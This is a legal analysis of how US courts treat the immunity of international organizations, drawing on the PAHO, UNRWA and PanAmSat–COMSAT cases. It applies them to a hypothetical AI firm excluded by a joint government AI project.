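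*Mendaro*'s test still applies after *Jam*. In *Rosenkrantz*, businessmen whom the Inter-American Development Bank had barred from its projects argued that its charter waived immunity. They said firms would be less afraid of unfair sanctions if courts could review them. According to Justia's *Noah Rosenkrantz v. Inter-American Development Bank* (2022), the D.C. Circuit found this argument at least "colorable", but weighed the benefits and drawbacks and found no waiver. A developer blacklisted by a joint AI project could expect the same result.

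### The Cuban doctors and the Washington bank account

In 2013 Brazil launched Mais Médicos ("More Doctors") to bring doctors to communities that lacked them, and Cuba sent thousands of health workers. *Ramona Matos Rodriguez, et al. v. Pan American Health Organization* (Henderson, 2022) describes the doctors' allegations. They allege that Brazilian officials proposed using PAHO as an intermediary to avoid a direct agreement with Cuba, because Brazil's Congress would have had to approve one and that could have caused controversy.

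Four of the doctors later escaped to the United States. In November 2018 they sued PAHO on behalf of about 3,500 colleagues. They alleged that Cuba had coerced them into going, restricted their movements and contact with their families, and threatened them with retaliation. One described a 6 p.m. curfew in the Amazon, according to *Cuban Doctors File $129 Million Lawsuit Against PAHO, Alleging Enforced Labor* (Ramos, 2026).

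According to the complaint, Brazil paid the money into PAHO's Citibank account in Washington. PAHO then sent 85% to Cuba and 10% to the doctors, and kept 5%. Ramos reports the plaintiffs' total as more than $2.3 billion, which would make PAHO's share about $115 million. PAHO says that the 5% covered its indirect costs and that it acted legally.

American trafficking law prohibits forcing people to work, transporting them for that purpose, and knowingly benefiting from a venture that uses forced labor. The doctors brought claims under all three rules, plus a racketeering claim. The trial judge, James Boasberg, held that PAHO was immune from the first two trafficking claims and most of the racketeering claim. He let the third trafficking claim go ahead, and PAHO appealed.

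### Why moving the money was enough

The D.C. Circuit ruled for the doctors in March 2022, in an opinion by Judge Henderson, who wrote *Rosenkrantz* two months later. PAHO first argued that a lawsuit has only one gravamen, in this case forced labor abroad, because the FSIA refers to what "the action" is based upon. Henderson replied that "action" can also mean a single claim, and that every claim in *Sachs* arose from the same accident. Courts in Washington therefore look for the gravamen of each claim separately. An excluded firm thus takes less risk by putting all its claims into one complaint there, though a separate suit over the software license would still be simpler.

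PAHO next made an argument like the one that had defeated the Indian plaintiffs in *Jam*. It said that moving money for a fee is harmless unless somebody at the other end is forcing people to work, so the conduct that injured the doctors took place in Cuba or Brazil. Henderson rejected this because Congress had made it illegal to benefit from forced labor. She held that if conduct is wrongful in itself, it is the core of the claim. PAHO had allegedly received, forwarded and kept the money through its Washington account, so the wrong was complete in the United States.

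The facts of the fishermen's and doctors' cases are more similar than the results suggest. Both organizations had their headquarters in Washington and did financial business there, and in both cases somebody else directly caused the harm in another country. The results differed because the plaintiffs used different laws. The fishermen relied mainly on ordinary tort law, under which lending money for a power plant is not wrongful, while the doctors used a statute aimed at those who profit from the harm.

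One could object that PAHO's fee was wrongful only because of events in Brazil, just as the IFC's loan was harmful only because of events at the plant. Henderson's distinction depends heavily on the wording of the trafficking law, and other courts might not accept it. But she was right that *Nelson*, *Sachs* and *Jam* all concerned torts committed abroad, and a footnote in *Sachs* had left open the possibility that other kinds of case would be treated differently.

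Boasberg had also rejected PAHO's argument that anything within its charitable mission was noncommercial, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *The Scope of Immunity for International Organizations Comes Under Scrutiny Again* (2021). He held that this argument would conflict with the FSIA's rule that an activity's purpose is irrelevant to whether it is commercial.

### The WHO Constitution's immunity clause

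PAHO also claimed immunity under a treaty, the Constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO). Article 67(a) promises the WHO such immunities "as may be necessary" for its work, and Article 68 says a separate agreement shall define them. Henderson assumed that the promise extended to PAHO, but held that it was not self-executing because the word "necessary" was too general for a judge to apply and Article 68 left the details to governments.

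The UN General Assembly had approved a separate agreement in 1947 that gave the WHO immunity from all legal process. The United States never ratified it, but PAHO argued that the country had implicitly done so by joining the WHO in 1948. Henderson disagreed, citing a 1970 Senate report which indicated that the United States had stayed out of such agreements because it thought the IOIA gave organizations enough immunity. The US government, which supported neither side in the appeal, also told the court that Article 67(a) was not self-executing.

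The ruling weakens Chief Justice Roberts's assurance in *Jam* that organizations can get more immunity from their treaties. Cleary Gottlieb notes that Breyer's dissent had anticipated this problem. The founders of a joint AI project might copy the WHO Constitution's wording because the UN Charter's is almost the same, but it would probably add no protection in the United States. They would need to spell out the immunity and, to be safe, have Congress enact it.

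### Nearly eight years on immunity alone

Henderson had to assume the doctors' allegations were true. PAHO then disputed the facts in a second motion to dismiss. It said that none of the program's money had ever entered the United States or an American bank account, and that its 5% was closer to sovereign activity than to a commercial fee. If PAHO is right about the bank account, the doctors will lose much of the American conduct that distinguished their case from *Jam*.

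The doctors asked for evidence, and the two sides negotiated over it for almost two years. In August 2024 Boasberg ordered PAHO to comply with ten requests for documents, answer two written questions and let the doctors question one official under oath. PAHO appealed this order too. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal on August 14, 2026, in *Ramona Matos Rodriguez, et al. v. Pan American Health Organization* (opinion by Garcia, 2026).

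An organization that loses a motion to dismiss over immunity can appeal immediately, because immunity is partly protection from the burden of a trial. Garcia held that PAHO could not immediately appeal an order for evidence. A court had already found that the complaint, if true, would defeat immunity. PAHO had then chosen to dispute the facts, and the order concerned those facts. The motion to dismiss is still pending, and PAHO can appeal again if it loses.

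*D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) welcomed the decision because it prevents an almost unlimited series of appeals. Its author had joined a brief urging the court to rule this way. But an organization can still bring two motions and two appeals before a court considers whether it did something wrong. An AI developer that could not train new models would probably be out of business by then.

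The ruling could help an excluded firm find out where the project signed its contracts or trained its models. However, Garcia's opinion does not discuss the IOIA's protection of archives. A project with secret training methods would surely invoke that protection, and might cite national security too.

### What a winner could collect

The IOIA gives an organization's property the same immunity from judicial process that foreign governments have. After *Jam*, this presumably means that the FSIA's rules on seizure apply. Section 1609 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code makes a foreign state's property in the United States immune by default, and section 1610 lists the exceptions. The most important one lets a winning plaintiff seize property that the state uses for commercial activity in the United States, if the state has waived its immunity from execution or the property was used for the commercial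 activity that the claim is based on. Another exception covers arbitration awards.

Section 1610 lets plaintiffs collect from more of a state-owned company's property than a government's. If the company lost its immunity under the commercial activity exception, the plaintiff can pursue any of its property in the United States, even property unrelated to the claim. A joint AI project might look like such a company, but the IOIA compares organizations with governments, which suggests that the stricter rule for governments applies. The project might also argue that the IOIA's separate ban on confiscation stops creditors entirely, but that seems doubtful because confiscation usually means a taking by a government.

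The plaintiff has to prove that the property is in commercial use. Showing that it falls outside the specially protected categories, such as military property and central bank assets, is not enough, as TLB's *D.C. Circuit Rejects FSIA Waiver Exception to Uphold Immunity of Sovereign-Owned Property* explains. In version A, data centers that served paying customers would be a reasonable target for a firm whose claim concerned those sales. A firm owed license fees for testing software might have to show which machines had run it. If a defense agency controlled the computers and used them for military work, they would probably be protected.

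Section 1611(a) of the U.S. Code, *Certain types of property immune from execution* (2019), forbids using court process against the property of organizations designated under the IOIA in a way that impedes payments to a foreign state. If the doctors won, they probably could not take money that PAHO was about to send to Cuba, but this rule would not protect the fee that PAHO kept. In a joint AI project, the rule could protect profits due to member governments. The firm might do better to pursue what American customers owed the project. That would also be its best chance in version B, since most of the project's property would be in Geneva.

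An organization's treaty can help a winning plaintiff collect. The charters of the World Bank and the IFC prohibit seizure of property only before a final judgment, which implies that creditors may seize it afterward. ESA's convention protects it from execution, except of arbitration awards. OSS Nokalva's first license, from which the parties had deleted the consent to New Jersey's courts, may therefore have been the easiest to collect on.

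### A firm with a contract

A cloud provider that the project hadn't paid, or a chipmaker whose order it had canceled, would have a strong case in version A, because buying chips and computing power is ordinary commerce, whatever the project does with them. In version B, the contract should at least require payment in the United States.

When a firm licenses data or models to the project, the larger danger is that the project will share them. Suppose a firm lets the project use its model for safety research, and the project gives copies to companies it has hired as developers, which compete with the firm. The facts of *OSS Nokalva* were nearly the same. The firm could sue for breach of contract, and perhaps for interference with its customers, since both claims would arise from the license. If the copying took place in Geneva, the firm would be much safer with a clause in which the project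 consents to suit in American courts.

ESA's defense shows that the clause should record the governing board's approval of the waiver, so that the project cannot later say its staff lacked authority. The contract should also waive immunity from execution. A chipmaker could probably insist on these terms because the project would need its chips. A small AI developer would have less bargaining power and might be wiser to ask for payment in advance.

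### A firm without one

A firm that applied unsuccessfully to become a developer would probably have had to reveal its training methods in the application. If the project leaked them to the winning applicant, the firm could rely on *Osseiran*, provided that the project's treaty contained a waiver like the World Bank's. Developers would be reluctant to apply to a project that could leak their secrets with impunity, so a waiver would benefit the project.

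A firm that never dealt with the project is in the same position on waiver as the fishermen, so it would need the commercial activity exception. *Rodriguez* is its best precedent. The firm should look for a law that makes the project's own conduct in the United States illegal, as the doctors did with the trafficking law. Antitrust law is a good candidate because it prohibits certain agreements between businesses. If the project agreed with chipmakers in California to cut the firm off, the firm could argue that the wrong took place there.

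Trade secrets law also fits, since it prohibits the knowing use or disclosure of stolen secrets. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, which covers part of the Midwest, allowed BP Chemicals to sue a Chinese company that had allegedly disclosed BP's secrets to American vendors. *Sachs* has since rejected that court's approach to "based upon", but the result would probably be the same under Henderson's approach, because the disclosure was wrongful in itself. The claim for interference with customers remains weaker, because it depends on what the customers did.

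The project would still argue that the firm's real injury came from the training ban, which its member states imposed. The firm could reply by citing Henderson's ruling that PAHO was not immune from a claim about its fee, even though, by the doctors' account, the Cuban government had harmed them far more. The antitrust claim is therefore stronger than *Jam* alone would suggest, at least in version A. In version B, the project could negotiate and sign the same supply agreements in Geneva, and the firm would have to show that the agreements had a direct effect in the United States.

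## The UNRWA cases: absolute immunity granted by treaty

The arguments that worked against ESA and PAHO help an excluded firm only if the joint AI project has restrictive immunity. If the project's treaty gave it absolute immunity, and US courts applied that treaty directly, even the claim over the unpaid software license would fail. The United Nations has this stronger immunity. Since 2024, plaintiffs in three American courts have tried to overcome it in suits against UNRWA, the UN agency that runs schools, clinics and aid programs for Palestinian refugees, and the US government changed sides during the litigation.

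### Immunity from every form of legal process

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations in 1946. Article II gives the UN and its property "immunity from every form of legal process", with no exception for commercial activity. The UN can expressly waive this immunity in a particular case, but even a waiver does not allow a creditor to seize UN property. A later article requires the UN to provide another way to settle contract disputes and similar private claims, and its suppliers usually get arbitration.

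The United States joined the convention only in 1970. In *Brzak v. United Nations* (2010), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the convention is self-executing. Cynthia Brzak, an American who worked for the UN refugee agency in Geneva, had sued the UN and the agency's former head over alleged sexual harassment and retaliation. The court relied partly on Senate records from 1970, in which officials said the convention would need no further legislation. The convention's wording also supports this reading, since a judge can apply immunity from "every form of legal process" as written, but would have to decide which immunities are "necessary" under the WHO Constitution.

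*Jam* did not change this, because the Supreme Court was interpreting the IOIA, and the convention is a separate source of immunity. Debevoise & Plimpton's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) notes that where the convention and the FSIA conflict, courts in New York follow the convention.

The convention has already barred a commercial claim. In *Sadikoğlu v. UN Development Programme* (2011), the plaintiff argued that the UN's development agency had only limited immunity, which did not cover its commercial dealings. The US government replied that such a limit would conflict with the convention's plain language, as UNRWA (2026) recounted in a court filing, and the court dismissed the case.

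The UN also keeps its immunity when it fails to provide another remedy. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), Haitians who blamed UN peacekeepers for a cholera epidemic argued that the UN could not claim immunity because it had never set up the claims commission it had promised. The Second Circuit held that the UN loses its immunity only by expressly waiving it. If a joint AI project copied the UN's clause, promised to arbitrate outsiders' complaints and then never appointed an arbitrator, an American court would probably still dismiss an excluded firm's suit.

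### One lawsuit, two administrations

In *Estate of Kedem v. UNRWA*, victims of the October 7, 2023 attack on Israel and their relatives sued UNRWA and seven of its current and former officials in federal court in Manhattan. They allege that UNRWA knowingly helped Hamas, but no court has considered whether this is true. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Accusing UN Agency of Aiding Hamas Attack*, they also alleged that $1 billion had passed through a Manhattan bank account. Such a link to the United States helped the Cuban doctors in their case against PAHO, but it does not affect immunity under the UN convention.

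No president has designated UNRWA by name under the IOIA, so the parties argued mainly about whether the convention covers it. The convention protects "the United Nations", which American courts have taken to include the UN's six principal organs, such as the General Assembly, and the subsidiary organs they create. The term does not include specialized agencies such as the WHO, which states set up by separate treaties. Those agencies have their own immunity convention, which the United States never joined.

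In July 2024 the Biden administration told the judge, Analisa Torres, that UNRWA was a subsidiary organ and had absolute immunity. On April 24, 2025, under President Trump, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) told her this was wrong. It argued mainly that the General Assembly can create subsidiary organs only to perform its own functions, which are to debate, recommend and approve budgets, and that it has no power to run schools and hospitals, so it cannot give anyone else that power. The department added that UNRWA has its own staff rules, signs its own contracts and gets more than 90% of its core funding from voluntary contributions. It concluded that UNRWA is more like a specialized agency, and warned that the UN could otherwise "manufacture immunity at will" by creating new bodies.

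Torres dismissed the case on September 30, 2025. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration's Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case* explains that she found the convention "unambiguously" protects UNRWA as a subsidiary organ. Her evidence included General Assembly resolutions and the UN's organization chart. She said courts ordinarily give significant weight to the government's reasonable reading of a treaty but do not have to follow it, and she gave little weight to either administration's view. She refused to make an exception for violations of the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture.

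The officials were immune too, so an excluded firm could not avoid a similar treaty simply by suing the project's director for official decisions.

The blog describes the case as easy and the result as correct, but criticizes Torres for making the plaintiffs prove that UNRWA was not immune. It argues that immunity under the convention is a defense, which the defendant should have to establish. The burden of proof would matter to a firm suing a new body whose legal status was unclear.

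### The arguments on appeal and in Washington

A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the Associated Press that UNRWA has some immunity, but not for helping to commit atrocities (*Judge dismisses lawsuit claiming UN agency enabled Hamas' deadly attack on Israel*, 2025). The plaintiffs appealed to the Second Circuit, and the US government filed a brief supporting them. The appeal was pending in April 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

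Another group of plaintiffs sued in Washington on July 31, 2025, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Estate of Sivan Sha'arabany, et al. v. UNRWA USA National Committee Inc*. The U.S. government set out its position in that case in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on April 3, and UNRWA responded three weeks later. That judge does not appear to have ruled on UNRWA's immunity either. In the third suit, in Delaware, UNRWA (2025) has also asked the court to dismiss the case.

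The narrowest reading of the convention comes from three former US attorneys general and ten other former officials, lawyers and scholars, who submitted a brief in the appeal. In *Motion of Former National Security and Foreign Policy Officials for Leave*, Mukasey, Meese, Barr and colleagues (2026) argue that "the United Nations" means only the UN itself. They point out that another article gives immunity to countries' representatives to the UN's "principal and subsidiary organs", so the drafters could have named the organs in Article II if they had wanted to protect them. But the UN acts through its organs, and an immunity that covered none of them would protect very little. The government, by contrast, accepts that the convention covers subsidiary organs and denies only that UNRWA is one.

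The government's own theory has a similar problem, because it seems to threaten the immunity of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency. The General Assembly has no more power to run a children's fund than a school system. Courts have upheld immunity for UNICEF, the UN refugee agency and the UN Development Programme, which each have more than 14,000 staff and mostly do practical work. UNRWA notes that the government supported dismissal in nearly all of those cases. The U.S. government replies that UNRWA is unique because it has more than 30,000 employees and provides public services to an entire area. This distinguishes UNRWA from UNICEF, but it does not explain why the General Assembly would have had the power to create UNICEF but not UNRWA.

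UNRWA also relies on the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly set up the subsidiary organs "it deems necessary", and on two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In a 1962 opinion about a peacekeeping force, the court refused to limit the General Assembly to discussion and recommendations. In October 2025, the court described UNRWA as a subsidiary organ with immunity under the convention.

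The government has better evidence in UNRWA's early history. The General Assembly did not call the agency a subsidiary organ in the 1949 resolution that created it, and asked governments to grant it immunity, a request that would have been unnecessary if the convention already applied. Egypt, Lebanon and Israel later made separate agreements about UNRWA's immunity, although all three had joined the convention. In the 1950s some courts in the region held that UNRWA was not a UN organ. UNRWA answers that the resolutions creating UNICEF and UNHCR do not use the term "subsidiary organ" either, and that many countries had not yet joined the convention in 1949. It also says that the United States itself drafted later resolutions confirming UNRWA's status.

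Both sides also rely on what senators heard before they approved the convention in 1970. The State Department said it would make only minor changes to the immunity the UN already had under the IOIA. When Senator J. William Fulbright asked whether it covered specialized agencies, the department's legal adviser said that they had a separate convention, which was not before the Senate. Mukasey and colleagues infer that the Senate did not mean to protect bodies like UNRWA. But two State Department officials had already testified to Congress in 1967 that UNRWA was a subsidiary organ.

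### How much the government's view counts

The Supreme Court has said that the executive branch's interpretation of a treaty deserves "great weight". The government argues that its current interpretation deserves this weight even if an earlier administration disagreed. To support this, Mukasey and colleagues cite *Sumitomo Shoji America v. Avagliano* (1982), in which the State Department had changed its mind about a treaty and the Court gave great weight to the newer view. They add that the Biden administration wrote only two paragraphs about UNRWA's immunity, while the Trump administration gave detailed reasons.

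*Sumitomo* is weaker support than it looks, because the Court thought the department's new view matched the treaty's plain text and so did not have to choose between them. UNRWA's lawyers say that the government is contradicting a position it held for 75 years, and they quote the international lawyer Lori Damrosch, who wrote that the new position has "little credibility". If courts always deferred to the current administration, an organization could gain or lose its immunity with every election, even if the treaty stayed the same.

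The government's view is likely to matter most when the text is unclear. An excluded firm that persuaded a president to oppose the joint AI project's immunity would gain an influential ally in court, but that might not defeat a clearly written clause.

### What a similar clause would do for a joint AI project

If the project's treaty copied the UN's immunity clause and the United States ratified it as self-executing, all four of the company's claims would fail unless the project waived its immunity. It would no longer matter whether the project was in the United States or Geneva, whether its conduct was commercial, or where the gravamen of the suit lay.

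Even a firm with a contract would be less secure under the UN's clause than under the IOIA, which mentions waiver by contract. The UN's clause mentions only waiver "in any particular case", so the project could argue that a general consent to lawsuits, signed years before the dispute, does not count. Arbitration would be safer, but the firm might be unable to enforce an award in an American court if the project refused to pay.

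The UNRWA cases also show why the project's founders would need to specify which bodies the clause covers. They might set up one company to own the data centers and another to sell access to the models. If the treaty mentioned neither, an excluded firm could argue that the companies were separate from the project, as the Justice Department argued about UNRWA. Private developers hired by the project would have an even weaker claim to immunity, since a contractor does not become part of an organization by working for it.

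A treaty would also protect the project better against a later president. While arguing against UNRWA, the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that the president's power to revoke immunity under the IOIA does not cover immunity under the convention. If UNRWA had depended on an IOIA designation, President Trump could have revoked it by executive order. Cutting off the agency's funding might also have weakened the designation, since the department doubted that UNRWA could still meet the IOIA's participation test.

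| | Designation under the IOIA | Self-executing treaty modeled on the UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the United States | Congress or a treaty provides for US participation, and the president designates the organization | Two thirds of the senators present consent, and the president ratifies |
| Commercial claims | Courts can hear them if they have the required link to the United States | Courts must dismiss them unless the organization waives its immunity |
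| How a president could end it | Revoke the designation | Withdraw from the treaty |
| How Congress could end it | Pass a statute | Pass a statute that overrides the treaty in US courts |

The United States could end treaty immunity by withdrawing from the treaty that grants it. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Jimmy Carter withdrew from the defense treaty with Taiwan this way, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to his decision in 1979. What the United States would give up by withdrawing depends on where the project's founders put the immunity clause. If it is in the constituent treaty, a president could remove it only by taking the United States out of the project and, under Forethought's design, giving up 52% of the votes. If it is in a separate protocol, like the one CERN's members added in 2004, a president might be able to leave the protocol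 and stay in the project.

### Where an excluded firm could lobby

The president would send the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee would normally hold hearings on it. If all 100 senators voted, 34 could block it. But a firm that wanted only to preserve its right to sue would have trouble persuading 34 senators to reject the whole project. It could instead ask the Senate to declare that the immunity clause is not self-executing. The Senate has attached such declarations to many treaties. With this one, the project would have only its IOIA immunity in American courts until Congress passed another act.

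The president could also ask both houses to approve the project by ordinary statute. This takes a simple majority in each house, though a bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Congress can grant absolute immunity by statute, as it did in 1945 when it gave the immunity provisions in the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement full force in US law. An excluded firm would have more opportunities to influence a statute than a treaty, because it could also lobby House committees and ask for amendments. An executive agreement that Congress never approved would probably not give the project absolute immunity, since courts generally do not let such agreements override existing statutes like the FSIA.

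Whichever route the president chose, Congress could make its funding conditional on the project's accepting lawsuits over contracts and trade secrets, or on an independent tribunal for outsiders' complaints. The firm might find allies among chipmakers and cloud providers, which would want to be able to sue the project over unpaid bills. They would also have more influence than the firm because the project needs them. But they would have less reason to support an exception for antitrust claims, since the firm might accuse them of taking part in the violation.

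The firm should also pay attention to what officials tell Congress. More than 50 years after Fulbright asked about specialized agencies, lawyers are still arguing over the answer. A sympathetic senator could ask the State Department whether the immunity covers the project's commercial sales and any company the project sets up to make them.

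## PanAmSat and Intelsat: a private rival sues a treaty body's US representative

PanAmSat is the one company that has already been in nearly the position of an excluded AI firm, and lobbying worked better for it than litigation. It owned the first commercial satellite to carry international traffic outside Intelsat, the treaty organization that then dominated the business. In 1989 it sued COMSAT, the private American company that represented the United States in Intelsat, for trying to drive it out of the market. PanAmSat lost after almost eight years. By then US policy had opened most of the market to it, and in 2000 Congress removed the immunity that had defeated its lawsuit.

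### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s a global satellite network looked too risky for any one company to build. Congress therefore created COMSAT, a for-profit corporation with private shareholders, in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. In 1964 the United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat under an interim agreement, which was replaced by a permanent one in 1973. By 1996 Intelsat had 139 member countries and 24 satellites, according to *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

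Intelsat had three decision-making bodies. Member governments, called "parties", met every two years in the Assembly of Parties to discuss general policy. Each government named a "signatory", usually the national telephone company, to invest in Intelsat and sell its services at home. The signatories met once a year in the Meeting of Signatories, where each had one vote. The Board of Governors, made up mostly of the largest investors, ran the satellite system, and its members voted in proportion to their investment. A director general in Washington handled daily business.

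COMSAT was Intelsat's US signatory and its largest investor, with 19% of the shares in 1996. It represented the United States in Intelsat's meetings, under voting instructions from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It was also a common carrier, a regulated company that sells communications services to the public, and it was the only American company that could buy capacity directly from Intelsat to resell.

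The other signatories had conflicts of interest too. The GAO cites FCC data showing that 71% of them were also the regulators who decided which satellite companies could operate in their countries. They shared in Intelsat's profits, so they had a financial reason to turn its rivals away.

Rivals also faced a review by Intelsat itself. Under Article XIV(d) of the 1973 agreement, a country that wanted to allow a separate international satellite system first had to consult Intelsat about whether the system would interfere with Intelsat's signals or cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". The FCC would not issue a final license until this consultation was complete, so an American company could not operate without it. Several companies told the GAO that they had been forced to give confidential business plans to a future competitor. COMSAT denied that the plans contained anything Intelsat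 could use.

Christine Varney, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, criticized the economic test in remarks printed in the OECD's *The Reform of International Satellite Organisations* (1996). She argued that the test protected competitors, when competition policy should protect competition. Intelsat charged the same rates everywhere, and its supporters feared that private companies would take the profitable routes and leave it unable to serve poor countries. Varney doubted that Intelsat subsidized those countries. She noted that PanAmSat had started with routes between the United States and South America, not the busy North Atlantic, where a company looking for easy profits would have gone.

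### What PanAmSat alleged

In 1983, several American companies asked the FCC for permission to compete with Intelsat. According to the trial judge in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications v. Comsat Corp* (Keenan, 1996), Intelsat's signatories responded in April 1984 by voting unanimously not to sponsor separate systems, and they reaffirmed the decision in 1985 and 1986. COMSAT voted for the 1984 resolution, but at the same meeting it also presented the US position in favor of separate systems, as the State Department had ordered.

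PanAmSat got its final license in September 1987, and its first satellite was due to go up the following June. It still needed "landing rights", or permission to deliver a signal, in every country it wanted to serve, and it usually had to get them from the local signatory or with its help. In July 1989 PanAmSat and its founder, Reynold Anselmo, sued COMSAT in federal court in New York. They did not sue Intelsat. Judge Jon Newman of the Second Circuit later summarized the complaint. According to Newman (1991), in *Alpha Lyracom Space Communications, Inc. v. Communications Satellite Corporation*, PanAmSat alleged that COMSAT, often together with Intelsat or other signatories, had:

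- passed the resolution to boycott competing systems;
- delayed the consultations that competitors had to complete;
- set prices without regard to cost and bought more satellite capacity than it needed;
- agreed with European signatories on a joint service and its prices, and formed joint ventures with South American ones;
- refused to do business with PanAmSat, and filed a sham objection to Anselmo's application to defer income tax;
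- told potential customers that PanAmSat would not get enough satellite capacity or finish its consultations in time.

PanAmSat claimed that this conduct violated the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and interfered with its prospective customers. An excluded AI firm could make much the same claims against a joint AI project and the participating companies.

### Why a private company counted as a representative

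COMSAT was not a government or an international organization, so it based its claim of immunity on paragraph 16 of the 1976 Headquarters Agreement between the United States and Intelsat. That paragraph gave "the representatives of the Parties and of the Signatories" immunity from suit and legal process for official acts within their functions. Keenan held in 1990 that COMSAT was a representative of a party, the United States, and dismissed the complaint.

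On appeal, PanAmSat argued that paragraph 16 protected individuals, such as the delegates whom governments and signatories sent to meetings. The drafters could have listed the signatories themselves if they had wanted to protect them. The neighboring paragraphs also seemed to be about individuals.

Newman thought these arguments had "some force" but agreed with Keenan. The Headquarters Agreement was meant to carry out the 1973 agreement, which required the United States to grant appropriate immunities to signatories as well as to their representatives. PanAmSat's reading would also, oddly, have given immunity to Intelsat, the member governments and every individual delegate, but not to a private signatory like COMSAT. Newman added that both an executive order and PanAmSat's own complaint called COMSAT the designated US representative to Intelsat.

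Newman's other reason was Congress's intent in 1962. Congress had required COMSAT to take part in Intelsat under the direction of the executive branch, which included deciding how much competition Intelsat would permit. Newman quoted Keenan's view that Congress could not have meant COMSAT to do this "at its own antitrust peril". He compared COMSAT to private companies that act on the orders of a US state, which courts sometimes exempt from antitrust law.

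The 1962 act seems to imply the reverse, because it requires COMSAT's activities to be "consistent with the Federal antitrust laws". Newman held that this requirement applied only to COMSAT's business as a common carrier. When Congress debated the act, its main antitrust worry was that the telephone companies that owned part of COMSAT would use it against their competitors. A Justice Department official had also testified that COMSAT would not break antitrust law merely by doing what the act permitted.

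Newman's argument about Congress is persuasive for anything the government told COMSAT to do, but weaker for the boycott resolution. COMSAT voted for that resolution at a meeting where it was also presenting the government's case for separate systems, so the vote hardly reflected American policy. But the immunity covered all of COMSAT's official acts as signatory, whether or not anyone had ordered them. Keenan later said it was the executive branch's job, not his, to decide whether COMSAT was representing the country properly.

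PanAmSat's other possible way around the immunity was a waiver, since paragraph 16 allows the parties to waive immunity for their representatives. If COMSAT was a representative of the United States, the US government could presumably have waived COMSAT's immunity and let the suit continue, but it never did. An excluded AI firm should look for a similar waiver provision, because a government that will not leave a project may still be willing to let one company be sued over its conduct.

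### Signatory or common carrier?

COMSAT was immune from suit for what it did as signatory, but not for what it did as a common carrier. Newman thought a few of the allegations might concern its work as a common carrier, so he sent the case back to let PanAmSat rewrite its complaint.

Newman warned PanAmSat not to assume that COMSAT lost its immunity whenever it acted alone, since it could also act alone as signatory. He also warned against presenting complaints about COMSAT's conduct as signatory as complaints about its conduct as a common carrier. The original claim for interference with customers failed this test entirely, because he thought it was about COMSAT's part in the consultations.

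This line is hard to apply. Suppose a COMSAT salesman told a television network that PanAmSat would never get through its consultation. He would be speaking as a seller, but the network would believe him because COMSAT sat on the bodies that decided. PanAmSat's new complaint mostly repeated the old allegations and added that COMSAT had acted outside its role as signatory throughout. Keenan let this version go ahead in 1993 because at that stage he had to accept PanAmSat's allegations as true.

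### The missing defendants

Keenan had given a second reason for dismissing the original complaint. Rule 19 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure may require a judge to dismiss a case if someone with an important stake in it cannot be brought into court. Keenan held that Intelsat, its member countries and their signatories were all such "indispensable parties". Newman did not decide whether this was right. He expected the problem to disappear if PanAmSat complained only about COMSAT's business as a carrier.

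This rule could be as big an obstacle to an excluded AI firm as immunity. A firm that cannot sue the project may sue one of its participants instead, and the participant may argue that the case cannot proceed without the project. In *Republic of Philippines v. Pimentel* (2008), the Supreme Court ordered a dispute over a former dictator's assets dismissed because the Philippine government had a serious claim to the money and was immune from suit.

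But the rule should not stop every such case. The Supreme Court held in *Temple v. Synthes* (1990) that a plaintiff wronged by several parties together need not sue them all. PanAmSat's request for damages from COMSAT seems to fit that rule. PanAmSat also asked for a court order against COMSAT's conduct, and Keenan's reasoning was stronger on that request, because an order about how COMSAT voted would have affected every other member. A firm that wants to avoid dismissal might therefore ask only for damages.

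In 1994 PanAmSat tried to add 17 foreign telephone companies, 15 of them signatories, as defendants. Keenan refused to allow it, partly because the two sides had already gathered most of their evidence and partly because of his earlier rulings. A firm in PanAmSat's place should probably name the foreign participants in its first complaint, even if it expects some to be immune.

### A boycott resolution the court would not consider

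PanAmSat's remaining theory was that COMSAT had conspired with telephone companies in 15 countries, from Chile to Germany, to deny it landing rights and refuse to deal with it. In gathering evidence, the two sides questioned more than 35 current and former COMSAT employees and produced over 330,000 pages of documents, but they could not ask about the boycott resolution.

The dispute had to be settled when PanAmSat sought to question Richard Colino. He had worked for COMSAT in the 1970s and then run Intelsat from 1983 to 1986, when the signatories passed and reaffirmed the resolution. The magistrate judge supervising the evidence let PanAmSat ask him about COMSAT's business as a carrier. She barred questions about what he had learned as head of Intelsat, what COMSAT had done as signatory, and how anyone had carried out the resolution.

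PanAmSat objected that this let signatories plan illegal conduct in Intelsat's meetings without being liable for it. They could have agreed on a boycott anywhere, it said, and should not gain protection by doing so in an official session. It also argued that even if nobody could sue over the resolution, the resolution could still be used as evidence of what COMSAT intended when it acted as a carrier. Courts in other antitrust cases had allowed plaintiffs to use lawful acts as evidence of motive.

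Keenan rejected these arguments. He wrote that the cases PanAmSat cited involved exemptions from antitrust liability, while the signatories had immunity from "suit and legal process", which is much broader. He treated questions about the resolution as a form of legal process. He said he would take a different view in a criminal case, though paragraph 16 makes no exception for crimes.

Keenan's ruling deprived PanAmSat of its best evidence but protected no secrets, because PanAmSat already had the official records of the meetings and COMSAT's president had discussed the resolutions before a House committee in 1984. An antitrust plaintiff cannot prove a conspiracy just by showing that several companies behaved alike, since each may have had its own reasons. It needs evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions, and a unanimous written promise not to help competitors would have been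 close to ideal.

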